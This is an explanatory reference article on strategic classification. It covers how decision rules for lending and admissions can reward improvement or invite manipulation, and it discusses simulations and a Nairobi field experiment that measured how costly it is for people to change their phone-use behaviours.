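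Whether an alterable feature deserves more weight depends on how it is labeled, and some labels are debatable. In the German loan data, Chen and colleagues count savings and current-account balances as improvable, but a borrower can inflate a balance for two weeks with a relative's money. They also count missed payments as improvable. The rule would accept one rejected applicant if, among other changes, the number of missed payments fell from one to none. Paying on time from now on would make the applicant a better risk, but it would not remove the payment already missed, so that feature is fixed for this year's loan.

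Even a good rule of this kind can't make people choose improvement alone. Anyone who could get in that way could also get in with the lowest-cost mixture of improvement and manipulation, which usually costs less. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) describes the choice between improving and manipulating when neither is certain to work. If acceptance is worth 1, an applicant improves only if improving raises the chance of acceptance, compared with manipulating, by more than its extra cost. For example, if manipulation costs 0.2 and works half the time, an improvement that costs 0.5 has to work more than 80% of the time.

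### When a rule can reward honest effort

One action can affect several features, which gives the decision-maker another way to encourage it. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who grades a test and homework. The teacher sees the marks but not how the student earned them. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework alone.

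Cheating raises the test mark faster than studying does, and copying raises the homework mark faster, yet the teacher can still get the student to study. If each mark makes up half of the grade, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of either shortcut adds 1.5. Study is the best choice as long as the test makes up between one-third and two-thirds of the grade. If the test counts for more than two-thirds, the student cheats.

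Kleinberg and Raghavan's general condition depends on how much time a student would need to match an hour of study by other means. Here it takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, more than an hour in total, so some set of weights makes study worthwhile. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, the student could match it with 20 minutes of each shortcut and have 20 minutes left over. No rule could then get the student to study unless it sometimes penalized higher marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule without such penalties can produce a given pattern of effort, a linear rule can too.

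Fixing features that people change together can be a good way to discourage manipulation, but it can also remove the only reason for honest work. Suppose the homework has already been marked when the student learns the grading scheme. The student can then change only the test score, and 40 minutes of cheating now raise the grade as much as an hour of study, so no weight on the test will get the student to study.

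The theorem concerns a single student whose options the teacher knows. If students differ in how easily they can cheat, the weights that suit one may not suit another. A rule can also reward changes that hurt people. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern that when child-welfare risk scores count a family's use of food stamps and public housing, families may avoid help they need in order to look less risky.

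### When some of what matters is unseen

Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, look for the rule that most raises people's average quality. Quality is a weighted sum of many features, but the decision-maker sees only some of them. All features are equally easy to change, and the effort required depends on the straight-line distance between a person's old and new feature values.

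When every extra point is rewarded, the best linear rule is the *projection* of true quality onto the visible features. If the features are recorded separately, this rule leaves out the hidden features and scales up the true weights of the visible ones by the same factor, as far as allowed. Suppose quality depends on coursework, reading and persistence with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, and the college can't see persistence. It should count coursework twice as much as reading.

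A statistician who wanted to predict quality would give reading extra weight if persistent students tend to read a lot, because reading partly stands in for persistence. But a student who reads more in response to the rule doesn't become more persistent, so the extra weight would reward the wrong activity. Unlike the best weights for prediction, the best weights for encouraging improvement therefore don't depend on how the features are distributed in the population.

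With an accept-or-reject threshold, the distribution matters again, since only people near the threshold respond. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with three features that contribute equally to quality, of which the college sees only the second and third. Everyone starts with zero on the first two, and values of the third are spread evenly over a wide range. Suppose that range is −10 to 10 and applicants will move up to 1 unit. The projection weights both visible features equally, and only about 7% of people are below its threshold and close enough to reach it. If the college instead requires 1 unit of the second feature and ignores the third, everyone responds, and average quality rises 20 times as much.

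That rule accepts everybody, so it is useless for choosing among applicants. Improvement and selection are separate aims, and a college with limited places can't pursue improvement alone.

### When better applicants find the change cheaper

An alterable feature can also deserve weight even when changing it doesn't improve anyone. Suppose half of a college's applicants would graduate, and the college offers an optional online course that teaches nothing useful. Nobody takes the course at present, so it doesn't help predict who will graduate. On a scale where a place at the college is worth 1, the effort of completing a unit of the course is 0.1 for applicants who would graduate and 0.25 for those who wouldn't, perhaps because the first group reads faster.

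If the college now requires five units for admission, the stronger applicants meet the requirement at a cost of 0.5 and get in, while the weaker ones don't try because their cost would be 1.25. The course now predicts perfectly which applicants are stronger because the college rewards it. Any requirement above 4 units and up to 10 works equally well. Spence's account of education follows the same logic. If the two costs were reversed, because weaker applicants had more money for tutors, a requirement of five units would admit only the weaker applicants.

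Old records can't reveal this kind of feature, and refitting can miss it too. The next example, calculated for this reference, drops the assumption in Ball's model that gaming ability is unrelated to quality. Quality and natural test scores each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to each other. Gaming ability has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.75 with quality. With no weight on the test, the mean squared error is 1.

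| How the college chooses the weight | Weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the rule to old records | 0 | 1 |
| Starts with some weight and refits | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Because gaming makes the scores informative here, a college with commitment uses the test more than the resulting data would justify, whereas in the previous section it used the test less. After students respond to a weight of 0.5, a regression on their scores gives 0.375, which could mislead an analyst into cutting the weight. If the correlation were only 0.45, repeated refitting would drive the weight to zero, even though committing to a weight of 0.32 would reduce the error slightly, to 0.96.

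The information may still not be worth having. In the course example, the stronger applicants each have to spend at least 0.4 and learn nothing. Autor points out in lecture notes on Spence's paper that people can have private reasons to reveal information whose value to society is less than the cost of conveying it. The case for the requirement is stronger if the course also teaches something. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* sets out models in which education costs differ between groups and productivity can depend on education.

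Whether the ability to game a feature is a good or bad sign is an empirical question. Both aptitude and money make a test easier to prepare for, and a college that sees only the score can't tell which one helped the applicant.

### Using only features that cause the outcome

A feature is *causal* if changing it would change the outcome. If only some features are causal, a decision-maker might use only those. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) notes that the standard model of gaming requires that no feature be causal.

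*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which the proposal works perfectly. In its lending example, income affects repayment, while education predicts repayment only because both depend on a family's social and economic position, which the lender can't see.

Suppose a borrower repays if income plus family help comes to at least 10, and family help is either 0 or 3. The lender can't observe family help, so it can't tell which borrowers with incomes between 7 and 10 will repay. It requires an income of 10. If borrowers are willing to raise their incomes by up to 3, everyone in that range reaches 10 and repays. Those who stay below 7 would have defaulted with or without help, so the lender classifies every borrower correctly.

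The rule also works if borrowers would raise their incomes by more than expected. If they would raise them by 5, more borrowers would reach 10, and they would repay too. The threshold shift for pure manipulation required an accurate estimate of how much people would change their features, but this rule requires only a lower limit on that amount. In simulations by Góis and colleagues, rules that also used the non-causal feature did badly when people made larger changes than the designer had expected.

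The result assumes that the ambiguous range is limited and that people can change their features enough to leave it. If borrowers would raise their incomes by only 2, every income requirement leads to some mistakes. A requirement of 10 turns away some borrowers who have help and would have repaid, and a lower one admits some who have no help and will default. In the simulations too, the most accurate rule gave some weight to the non-causal feature when people could make only small changes, and that weight fell to zero only as the possible changes grew. In actual lending, the ambiguous range may have no limit, since a borrower with a good income can fall ill or lose a job.

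For outcomes that are uncertain everywhere, Góis and colleagues prove a weaker, worst-case guarantee. They measure error by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a lender fits the best possible rule to old records using only causal features, the rule's error after people respond stays below a fixed limit. There is no such limit if the rule also uses non-causal features, though it can still be more accurate in a given population because it uses more information. Their simulations also assume that the causal feature is independent of the hidden factor. In lending, a hidden factor such as family wealth probably affects both income and repayment, and then the relation between income and repayment can change when people respond.

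Borrowers can also gain from the stricter rule if a default hurts them, for instance because they lose their home. Góis and colleagues give an example in which borrowers gain even though a default harms them less than the loan benefits them. They also prove that if borrowers care only about getting the loan and how much effort it takes, the stricter rule makes them worse off on average.

Another difficulty is that many useful features are not causes. A higher test mark doesn't make a student more able, but studying raises both marks and ability, so Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher can use marks to encourage it. A rule that used only causal features would have to ignore marks and reward studying directly, but the teacher can't observe studying. Identifying causal features is also hard, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge when they take their three categories as given. *Incentivizing Desirable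 Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) assumes that the decision-maker knows how the features affect one another, and still finds it computationally difficult to design a rule that encourages the right effort.

### Fixed features and causal features

Whether people can change a feature is a separate question from whether changing it would affect the outcome. People sometimes confuse the argument for causal features with the argument for fixed ones because both are arguments for using features that people can't fake.

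| | Causes the outcome | Only predicts the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Alterable** | Income, for a loan: weight rewards improvement | Unread books, for school results: weight rewards manipulation |
| **Fixed** | Algebra learned last year, for a degree: weight rewards no new effort | Parents' education, for a loan: weight rewards no effort |

Góis and colleagues assume that people can change every feature, so a non-causal feature is always open to gaming. If a non-causal feature is fixed, dropping it loses information without preventing any gaming. Suppose the lender in the example has an old record that shows whether a borrower has family help, and nobody can now alter it. The lender can require an income of 7 from borrowers with help and 10 from the others. With this rule, the lender makes no mistakes, however little people are willing to change. The rule also gives a borrower with help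 and an income of 5 a reason to reach 7, whereas the single requirement of 10 might have been out of reach.

The old record makes the decision more accurate, but it doesn't lead anyone to work harder. If a college relied only on such records, applicants couldn't game its rule, but they would also have no reason to study for it. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn against aiming for a rule that can't be gamed, because if people can't affect a rule's result, the rule can't encourage them to do anything worthwhile. A college that wants both accuracy and effort can predict with fixed features and reward only the alterable features that people raise mainly by learning.

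## Simulated lending and admissions

In a simulation, researchers take a set of records, which may be real, assume how people would respond to each rule, and calculate what the rule would then decide. The results suggest how large the effects in the previous sections might be, and what happens when a decision-maker keeps refitting its rule.

### Borrowers who all move together

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) simulated a lender that predicts whether borrowers will default. They used a public dataset from Kaggle, a data-science competition website, with records of 18,357 borrowers, 45% of whom had defaulted. In the simulation, borrowers could change three of the ten features: the share of their available credit that they were using, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. The other seven, including age and monthly income,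 were fixed.

The lender fits a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default. Borrowers want this sum to be as low as possible, and every reduction is worth the same to them. If the weight on an alterable feature is θ_j, a borrower's best response is to change that feature from x_j to

x_j − εθ_j.

The sensitivity ε is the inverse of the manipulation cost, so people change their features more when ε is larger. These changes never affect whether they default.

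The values of ε in the simulation included 0.01 and 80. Each feature had a standard deviation of 1, so every borrower changes a feature with a weight of 0.1 by 0.001 standard deviations when ε is 0.01 and by 8 when ε is 80. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but never settled when it was large. Adjusting the weights slightly after each round, instead of refitting them, gave the same pattern but took longer to settle.

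Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining settles if ε is below γ/β. Here γ is a lower limit on how sharply the lender's loss curves as the weights change, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each refit then multiplies the distance between any two starting rules by at most εβ/γ. Only ε = 0.01 met this condition, so retraining also settled in some cases that the theorem doesn't cover.

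The published results cover the distance between successive rules, their loss and their accuracy, but not whether the lender moved weight from the alterable features to the fixed ones. It had little reason to, because every borrower makes the same change. As in the earlier models with equal gaming ability, a lender with a freely adjustable intercept could keep its original weights, and it would settle after a single refit, whatever the value of ε. But the paper's loss function penalizes every coefficient and has no free intercept, so the lender must absorb part of the change by altering its weights. The failure to settle is therefore due to this restriction as well as to the borrowers' behaviour.

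*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) assumes a response that does destroy information. Applicants the model is likely to reject draw new values for their alterable features at random from the original population, much as someone might reword a rejected social media post and submit it again. If a random 40% of applicants redrew a feature, its correlation with default would fall by 40%, and a lender would have good reason to rely more on fixed features.

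Redrawn values also stay within the range of the original data, so nobody's features change by eight standard deviations. Mofakhami and colleagues prove that retraining converges when people respond this way, if small changes in the model's predictions cause only small changes in the data. Their proof covers neural networks, which don't meet the conditions of the earlier theorem.

### Why refitting can swing back and forth

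Retraining is less stable when some people can game a feature more easily than others. In the earlier scholarship example, natural scores had a variance of 1. If gaming ability has a variance of v and students respond to a weight of b, a regression on their scores gives a new weight of 1/(1 + vb²). Repeated refitting settles on one weight when v is below 4, but generally doesn't when v is above 4.

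Suppose v is 9 and the college starts with a weight of 1. Students prepare heavily, so the scores reveal little about them and the first refit cuts the weight to 0.10. The next class hardly prepares, which makes the scores informative again, and the second refit raises the weight to 0.92. The weight ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13, and the mean squared error between 5.2 and 0.76. If the college could commit to a weight of one-third, its error would be 0.56 every year. (These figures are this reference's own calculations.)

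Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated 10,000 people with three features. The correct decision gives a weight of 3 to the first feature and 0.1 to each of the others. The second feature is twice as hard to change as the first, and the third is four times as hard. A random half of the people can change their features ten times as easily as the rest. The decision-maker knows this distribution but can't tell who is in which half.

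| Rule | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Weight on feature 3 | Error on training data | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| First refit | −0.02 | 2.84 | −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Refit 1,000 times on all past data | 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 7.98 | 7.19 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

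Ordinary regression fits the old records almost perfectly but predicts poorly once people manipulate their features. The half who find manipulation easy add about 30 points to the first feature, which raises their scores by about 90, while the other half gain about 9. Adjusting the intercept would correct for the average gain, but the difference between the two halves would still leave an error of roughly 1,700.

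The initial refit stops using the first feature, which no longer predicts well, and approximates it with the other two. In the natural data, the second feature minus the third has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, so the second gets a large positive weight and the third a large negative one. People then raise the second feature and lower the third, and the new rule fails too. Since nobody now has a reason to change the first feature, it becomes a good predictor again, and the next refit restores its weight.

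An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018, revised 2023), used somewhat different costs, and the cycle continued for at least 1,000 rounds. By then, the weight on the first feature was alternating between 3.74 and 0.70. Each rule looked accurate on its training data, so an analyst who checked only that fit would have seen little sign of a problem.

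Pooling the data from every past round stops the swings, because the pool includes both years when people gamed the first feature and years when they didn't. The error falls to about 10 by the second refit and eventually to 7.19, close to that of the strategy-robust rule. In this example, anticipating manipulation mainly helps the decision-maker avoid the very large errors of the first two rounds.

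The strategy-robust rule gives most of its weight to the second feature, which is correlated with the first but harder to change. It gives almost none to the third, which is the hardest to change but only weakly related to the right decision. The rule is also far from accurate, since giving everyone the average decision would produce an error of about 10 and the best linear rule reduces that by only about a third.

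### Why LASSO can drop the wrong feature

Analysts often simplify a rule with LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. As the penalty grows, the weights of weak predictors fall to zero and those features drop out. LASSO chooses which features to keep by how well they predict in old records, without considering how easily people can change them. It can therefore still keep features that are easy to game, although a rule with smaller weights gives people less reason to manipulate.

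Björkegren and colleagues illustrate the problem with two uncorrelated features that have equal variance. The first has a true weight of 1.4 and a manipulation cost of 4, and the second has a true weight of 1 and a manipulation cost of 32. LASSO reduces both weights by the same amount, so when the second reaches zero, the first is still 0.4, even though the second feature's manipulation cost is eight times as high.

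Dropping the first feature and keeping the second at full weight would have reduced both the error on old records and a person's gain from gaming. Excluding unavoidable noise, the error would have been 1.96 instead of 2, and the gain would have been about 0.031 points per unit of gaming ability instead of 0.04.

Ridge regression has a similar weakness. It would shrink both weights in this example by the same percentage, so the easily changed feature would keep the larger weight. Björkegren and colleagues find that their strategy-robust method behaves much like ridge when all features are equally hard to manipulate. This agrees with the earlier Medicare analysis, in which uniform shrinkage worked best when features were about equally easy to inflate. LASSO does no harm when the weakest predictor is also the easiest to game, but only because it happens to drop the right feature.

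### SAT scores and extracurricular activities

Alhanouti and colleagues, whose model allows this year's rule to affect next year's manipulation costs, tested it on simulated university applicants. They drew SAT scores and numbers of extracurricular activities from American data for 2018–19 and standardized both. An applicant is qualified if

0.85 × SAT score + 0.15 × activities

exceeds a cut-off based on an SAT score of 1210 and four or five activities, though the simulation mislabels some applicants, mostly near the cut-off. The weights come from survey data on what colleges consider in admissions, so the simulation assumes that colleges' current priorities correctly define a qualified student.

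A place is worth 1 to an applicant. Raising the SAT score by d₁ standard deviations and activities by d₂ costs ½√(3d₁² + 6d₂²), so a given change in activities alone costs 1.41 times as much as the same change in the SAT score. The paper describes activities as twice as costly to change, but that is the ratio of the entries in the cost matrix, 6 and 3, before the square root is taken. If the college used weights of 0.85 and 0.15, an applicant for whom a place was just worth the cost would raise the SAT score by 1.15 standard deviations and activities by only 0.1.

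The weights the college uses in the first year limit how much costs can change by the second year. Under the simulation's formula, if the college gave no weight to either feature, the cost of changing an SAT score would rise by at least 80%. If it gave a weight of 1 to the SAT and none to activities, that cost could fall by as much as 55%.

Alhanouti and colleagues compared a rule that accounts for these effects with one that accounts only for the first year. In the second year, both colleges choose a new rule after learning the new costs. The table gives averages per 100 applicants.

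| | Year 1, anticipates costs | Year 1, ignores them | Year 2, anticipates costs | Year 2, ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 26.8 | 25.9 | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Qualified applicants who manipulate | 23.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Unqualified applicants who manipulate | 13.4 | 24.6 | 2.3 | 16.5 |

The college that plans ahead makes 31% fewer mistakes over the two years. Its first-year rule is slightly less accurate, but the difference is within the simulation's random variation. The harm to qualified applicants is clearer, since more than twice as many have to manipulate their features over the two years. Neither college's first-year rule is very accurate. Only about a quarter of applicants are qualified before the mislabelling, so a college that rejected everyone would probably have made a similar number of mistakes that year.

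All of the reduction in mistakes comes in the second year, when manipulation has become harder, so the result depends on how the rule is assumed to affect that difficulty. In the simulation, a smaller weight on the SAT tends to make SAT scores harder to manipulate the following year. But in the pandemic example that motivates the model, test preparation became cheaper when colleges relied less on tests. If that pattern were typical, a college that cut the weight on the test could make later manipulation easier.

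The formula for future costs also depends on the scale of the weights. If a rule accepts everyone with a total above zero, doubling both weights changes no decision and gives applicants no new reason to manipulate, but it widens the range of possible future costs in the simulation. Unless the scale is fixed, a college could appear to discourage manipulation just by writing the same rule with smaller weights.

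These results don't show how far the college shifted weight from the SAT to activities. They also come from a fast approximate method. In a separate comparison, that method's total loss was on average 24.5% above the best possible. The exact calculation took almost five hours, compared with about 12 seconds for the approximation.

### How much the assumed response matters

Except for the random redrawing that Mofakhami and colleagues study, these simulations assume that people know the weights and calculate their best response correctly. In the admissions survey described earlier, few people found the best response when the weights were unequal. Some conclusions still hold when people respond less strongly. If everyone in the three-feature simulation changed their features only half as much as the model predicts, the error of ordinary regression would fall from 4,198 to about 1,050, still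 far higher than the error from giving everyone the same decision.

A limit on how far people can change a feature would matter more. The people who game most easily in that simulation change the first feature by 30 standard deviations, which few real features would allow. If nobody could change a feature by more than two standard deviations, both halves of the population would raise the first feature by exactly two under ordinary regression, and the error would be about 36. Everyone's score would rise by nearly the same amount, so a new intercept would remove almost all of that error, and the decision-maker could keep its original weights.

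The best weights also depend on who can manipulate their features easily. Björkegren and colleagues simulated people with one easily changed feature, one that is almost fixed, and a hidden quality that also affects the right decision. Ordinary regression gives the easily changed feature a weight of 1.96 and has an error of 24.6 on old records. If people with more of the hidden quality find manipulation easier, the error falls to 20.5 once people respond to the rule. The strategy-robust rule reduces the error to 10.4, almost entirely by lowering the intercept; the weight on the easily changed feature only falls to 1.88.

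If those people find manipulation harder, the error of ordinary regression rises to 80.1. The strategy-robust rule cuts the weight on the easy feature to 0.31 and has an error of 29.5. The old records are the same in both cases, so a decision-maker cannot determine from them whether to keep the weight or cut it.

Errors in the estimated costs can also undo much of the benefit. In the 2023 version of the three-feature simulation, the strategy-robust rule had an error of 1.9 when the decision-maker knew everyone's costs in the training data and 3.4 when it knew only their distribution. When the decision-maker assumed that costs were twice their true level and ignored interactions between features, the error was 10.8, which was far below the 3,961 of ordinary regression but slightly worse than giving everyone the same decision. Björkegren and colleagues ran an experiment with smartphone users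 in Kenya to estimate such costs from real behaviour.

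## A field experiment that priced each behaviour

Phone-based lending spread quickly in Kenya during the 2010s. An app records how a borrower uses the phone, and an algorithm turns that record into a credit limit. In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan. Some borrowers learned to game the algorithms. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for several months, worked out what the algorithm rewarded, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

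They imitated such a lender in Nairobi, in an experiment that ended in January 2020, to test whether strategy-robust rules would outperform standard ones when real people responded to them. To build the robust rules, they first had to measure how much it costs people to change each feature and how much that cost differs between people, both of which the simulations had assumed. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so their app paid people for using their phones like a certain kind of person, such as a high earner. Making more phone calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so people who responded were manipulating their features rather than improving.

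Payments averaged between three and four dollars a week, a little less than the typical Kenyan phone loan of $4.80. But nobody had to repay them, so people may have tried harder than they would for a loan of the same size.

### Paying people to change one behaviour

The Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi, recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones and helped them install the app. The app recorded when they called and texted, which apps they used, where they went and how they charged their phones. From these records the researchers computed more than 1,000 features for each person each week. Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a new challenge, which ran until the following Tuesday. Busara sent the earnings by mobile money the next day.

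In control weeks, participants received a flat payment regardless of what they did, so those weeks showed how they normally behaved. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The app chose the behaviour and the rate at random. Some rates were negative, so participants lost money for each call or text.

Random reward rates let researchers work out the cost of changing a behaviour from how people respond. With quadratic costs, a person paid b per unit changes the behaviour by b/c units, so the cost parameter c is the reward per unit divided by the change. If a reward of 1 cent per text leads the average person to send 28.6 extra texts, c is 0.035.

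The responses fitted this formula reasonably well. People changed their behaviour roughly in proportion to the reward, as quadratic costs imply, though they reacted less to penalties than to bonuses. Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. When the app rewarded missed incoming calls, participants also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most of these side effects were too small or too uncertain to measure, so Björkegren and colleagues left out interactions between features from the final cost estimates.

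### What each behaviour cost

A table in the online appendix by Björkegren and colleagues lists the cost of 64 behaviours. Its last column gives the reward divided by the cost.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost (c) | Average change for a reward of 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Texts sent on the busiest day | 1.68 | 0.6 |
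| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Variation in texts sent from weekday to weekday | 28 | 0.04 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | 0.00005 |

Much of this is unsurprising. Texts are cheaper than calls, and it is easier to make a call than to get someone else to make one. Varying the number of texts from one weekday to the next was about 800 times as costly as sending more texts. But the figures for seconds and for variation are in different units, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. The estimates are also uncertain. In a simpler analysis, a reward of 1 cent added 24.5 texts, with a standard error of 16.

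Some of the high costs probably reflect confusion more than effort. A person paid to raise their busiest day's total of texts could do much the same as a person paid to raise their weekly total, because a text sent on the busiest day counts towards both. Yet the estimated cost of raising the busiest day's total is 48 times as high. Sending all the extra texts on one day is more tiresome than spreading them out, but that would explain only a factor of seven if each day had its own quadratic cost. Many participants may not have understood how to earn the reward.

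People may also have left their call length unchanged because they didn't know how to change it, and a feature is effectively fixed until people learn how. When the researchers later asked American online workers to guess how Kenyans would respond, one replied that he or she would ring a friend and leave the line open all day. Hardly anyone in Nairobi seems to have done this, though the price of calls may also have deterred them. The estimation method also pushes uncertain costs upwards, so a very high estimate means that the experiment detected almost no response. It doesn't show that people can't change the behaviour.

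People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change a given behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who rated their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than others did, but visible traits like this did not explain most of the differences.

People's responses differed most for the behaviours that were easiest to change. For each behaviour, Björkegren and colleagues estimated how much responses varied between people beyond their normal weekly fluctuations. This variation rose almost in proportion to the average response. If one person has two-thirds of the average gaming ability and another has four-thirds, a 1-cent reward leads the first to send 19 extra texts and the second 38, a difference of 19. The same reward for receiving calls adds 0.6 and 1.2 calls, a difference of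 0.6.

Texts should get less weight because participants differed so much in how many they would add or drop, not because texting is easy to change. These differences made a text count less informative about a person once it affected their pay.

### Two rules for spotting a high earner

The researchers then built two rules for each characteristic they wanted to predict. The standard rule used LASSO on data from the control weeks. The strategy-robust rule used the same penalty but took into account how people would respond. Neither could use more than three features, partly so that participants could read the rule on a small screen. These are the rules for income, with weights in cents per call or text:

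| Feature | Cost of changing it | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6pm to 10pm | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Constant | | 301.1 | 304.6 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The strategy-robust rule cuts the weight on calls by 13% and the weight on texts sent by 73%. It also replaces texts received with evening texts, which are about one and a half times as costly to change. A text sent in the evening counts both as a text sent and as an evening text, so it lowers the payment by a total of 0.228 cents, still much less than under the standard rule.

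An average participant had little to gain from gaming either rule. The costs and weights in the table imply that the best response would raise a payment of roughly three dollars by about 5 cents under the standard rule and 1 cent under the robust one.

Björkegren and colleagues predicted that disclosing the standard rule for income would raise its root mean squared error from $3.57 to $3.70. A gain of 5 cents each is far too small to cause that increase, so most of it must come from a few people who, in the model, are extraordinarily good at gaming the rule.

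The researchers partly chose how much ability these people have in the model. Individual responses were noisy, so the researchers shrank the estimated differences between people by an adjustable factor. Before they had any results from the full rules, they set this factor high enough for the robust rules to differ meaningfully from the standard ones. They later checked it against how people had responded and kept it in all but one week.

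The model did well at ranking the disclosed rules by their errors only when it allowed for a moderate amount of unexplained variation between people. With none, it did no better than assuming that nobody would respond, and with too much, it did worse.

### Errors when the rule was hidden and when it was disclosed

In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. The other characteristics were intelligence (measured by a non-verbal reasoning test), marital status, technical skill and several measures of social contacts and phone use. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the standard or the strategy-robust rule, and randomly chose whether to reveal it. Participants who saw the rule received a plain-language description of it and a calculator that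 showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts.

Participants who didn't see the rule guessed badly. Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the profitable direction when participants saw the rule, compared with 39% when they had to guess. In the income challenge, those who had to guess made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, although more calls and fewer texts would have earned them more. Most of the individual estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

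The table gives the errors in dollars. The first two rows are predictions from the training data, and the last two are results from the experiment.

| | Income, standard | Income, robust | All targets, standard | All targets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, nobody responds | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Predicted, rule disclosed | 3.70 | 3.59 | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Measured, rule hidden | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
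| Measured, rule disclosed | 3.68 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When participants could see the rules, the robust rules had 11% lower error than the standard ones across all targets, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). The income challenge alone is inconclusive. It had only 90 weekly observations from people who saw the standard rule and 74 from people who saw the robust one, and the difference between the rules could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

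Disclosure raised the error of the standard rules by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3% increase for the robust rules, but they measure it from the error of the standard rules when hidden. That is the right comparison for a lender that keeps a standard rule secret and is considering publishing a robust one instead. Measured from their own error when hidden, the robust rules' error rose by about 11%. A 2023 draft, written after the experiment had ended, put the two increases at 17% and 6%, so the figures changed because of the analysis.

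Some participants had earlier been paid to change the same behaviours that a rule used, which may have given them useful practice. When Björkegren and colleagues leave these people out, the disclosed standard rules have an error of $4.68 and the disclosed robust rules $4.11, almost the same gap as before. But in this smaller sample the standard rules had a larger error when hidden ($5.12) than when disclosed, though the estimate for hidden rules is very imprecise. The evidence that robust rules do better once people can see them is therefore firmer than the evidence on how much disclosure increases error.

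The choice of targets also favoured the robust method. Björkegren and colleagues chose targets partly on whether the standard and robust rules differed enough to be worth comparing. They acknowledge that this tends to select targets whose rules are sensitive to manipulation. For a typical target, the difference would probably be smaller.

A more basic limitation is that phone use, even with ten features, explained less than 3% of the variation in either income or intelligence. For intelligence, the ideal rule would have paid $10 to participants who scored above the median and nothing to the rest. Paying everyone $5 would have produced an error of about $5.00, while the standard rule had a predicted error of $4.97 even if nobody responded to it.

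The combined errors for all targets suggest the same problem. By a rough calculation, paying everyone the average amount would have been more accurate than using the disclosed robust rules, unless the standard rules explained at least a fifth of the variation in the control weeks. The experiment can therefore show that one rule withstands gaming better than another, but gives little reason to think either was worth using. The researchers attribute the weak predictions to observing a small, fairly similar group of people for a short time. A lender with years of repayment records might predict much better.

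Each challenge lasted less than a week, so participants had little time to learn from one another or find easier ways to change their numbers. Borrowers who face the same rule for years could do both, so some numbers would probably become easier to change. They could also discover a hidden rule by trial and error, as the fraudster with the SIM cards did, which would make secrecy less valuable than it was in Nairobi.

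The cost model identified vulnerable rules much better than it predicted how badly they would perform. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, far above the actual $4.64, but its prediction for the robust rules was only 11 cents too low. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker may not need precise cost estimates, as long as they are accurate enough to help it avoid rules that people can easily exploit. The earlier simulation with doubled costs indicates that there is a limit to how inaccurate the estimates can be.

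### Leaving out the easiest behaviours

Many organizations deal with gaming by excluding features they think people can change. Björkegren and colleagues compared this with their own method by using the estimated costs to simulate how participants would respond. They refitted the standard rule after restricting it to the costliest half of the behaviours, and then to the costliest quarter. No participant ever faced these restricted rules. The predicted errors, again in dollars, were:

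| Rule | Income, hidden | Income, disclosed | Intelligence, hidden | Intelligence, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all behaviours | 3.572 | 3.876 | 4.972 | 4.988 |
| Standard, costliest half | 3.602 | 3.602 | 4.991 | 4.991 |
| Standard, costliest quarter | 3.615 | 3.615 | 4.999 | 4.999 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.584 | 3.591 | 4.973 | 4.975 |

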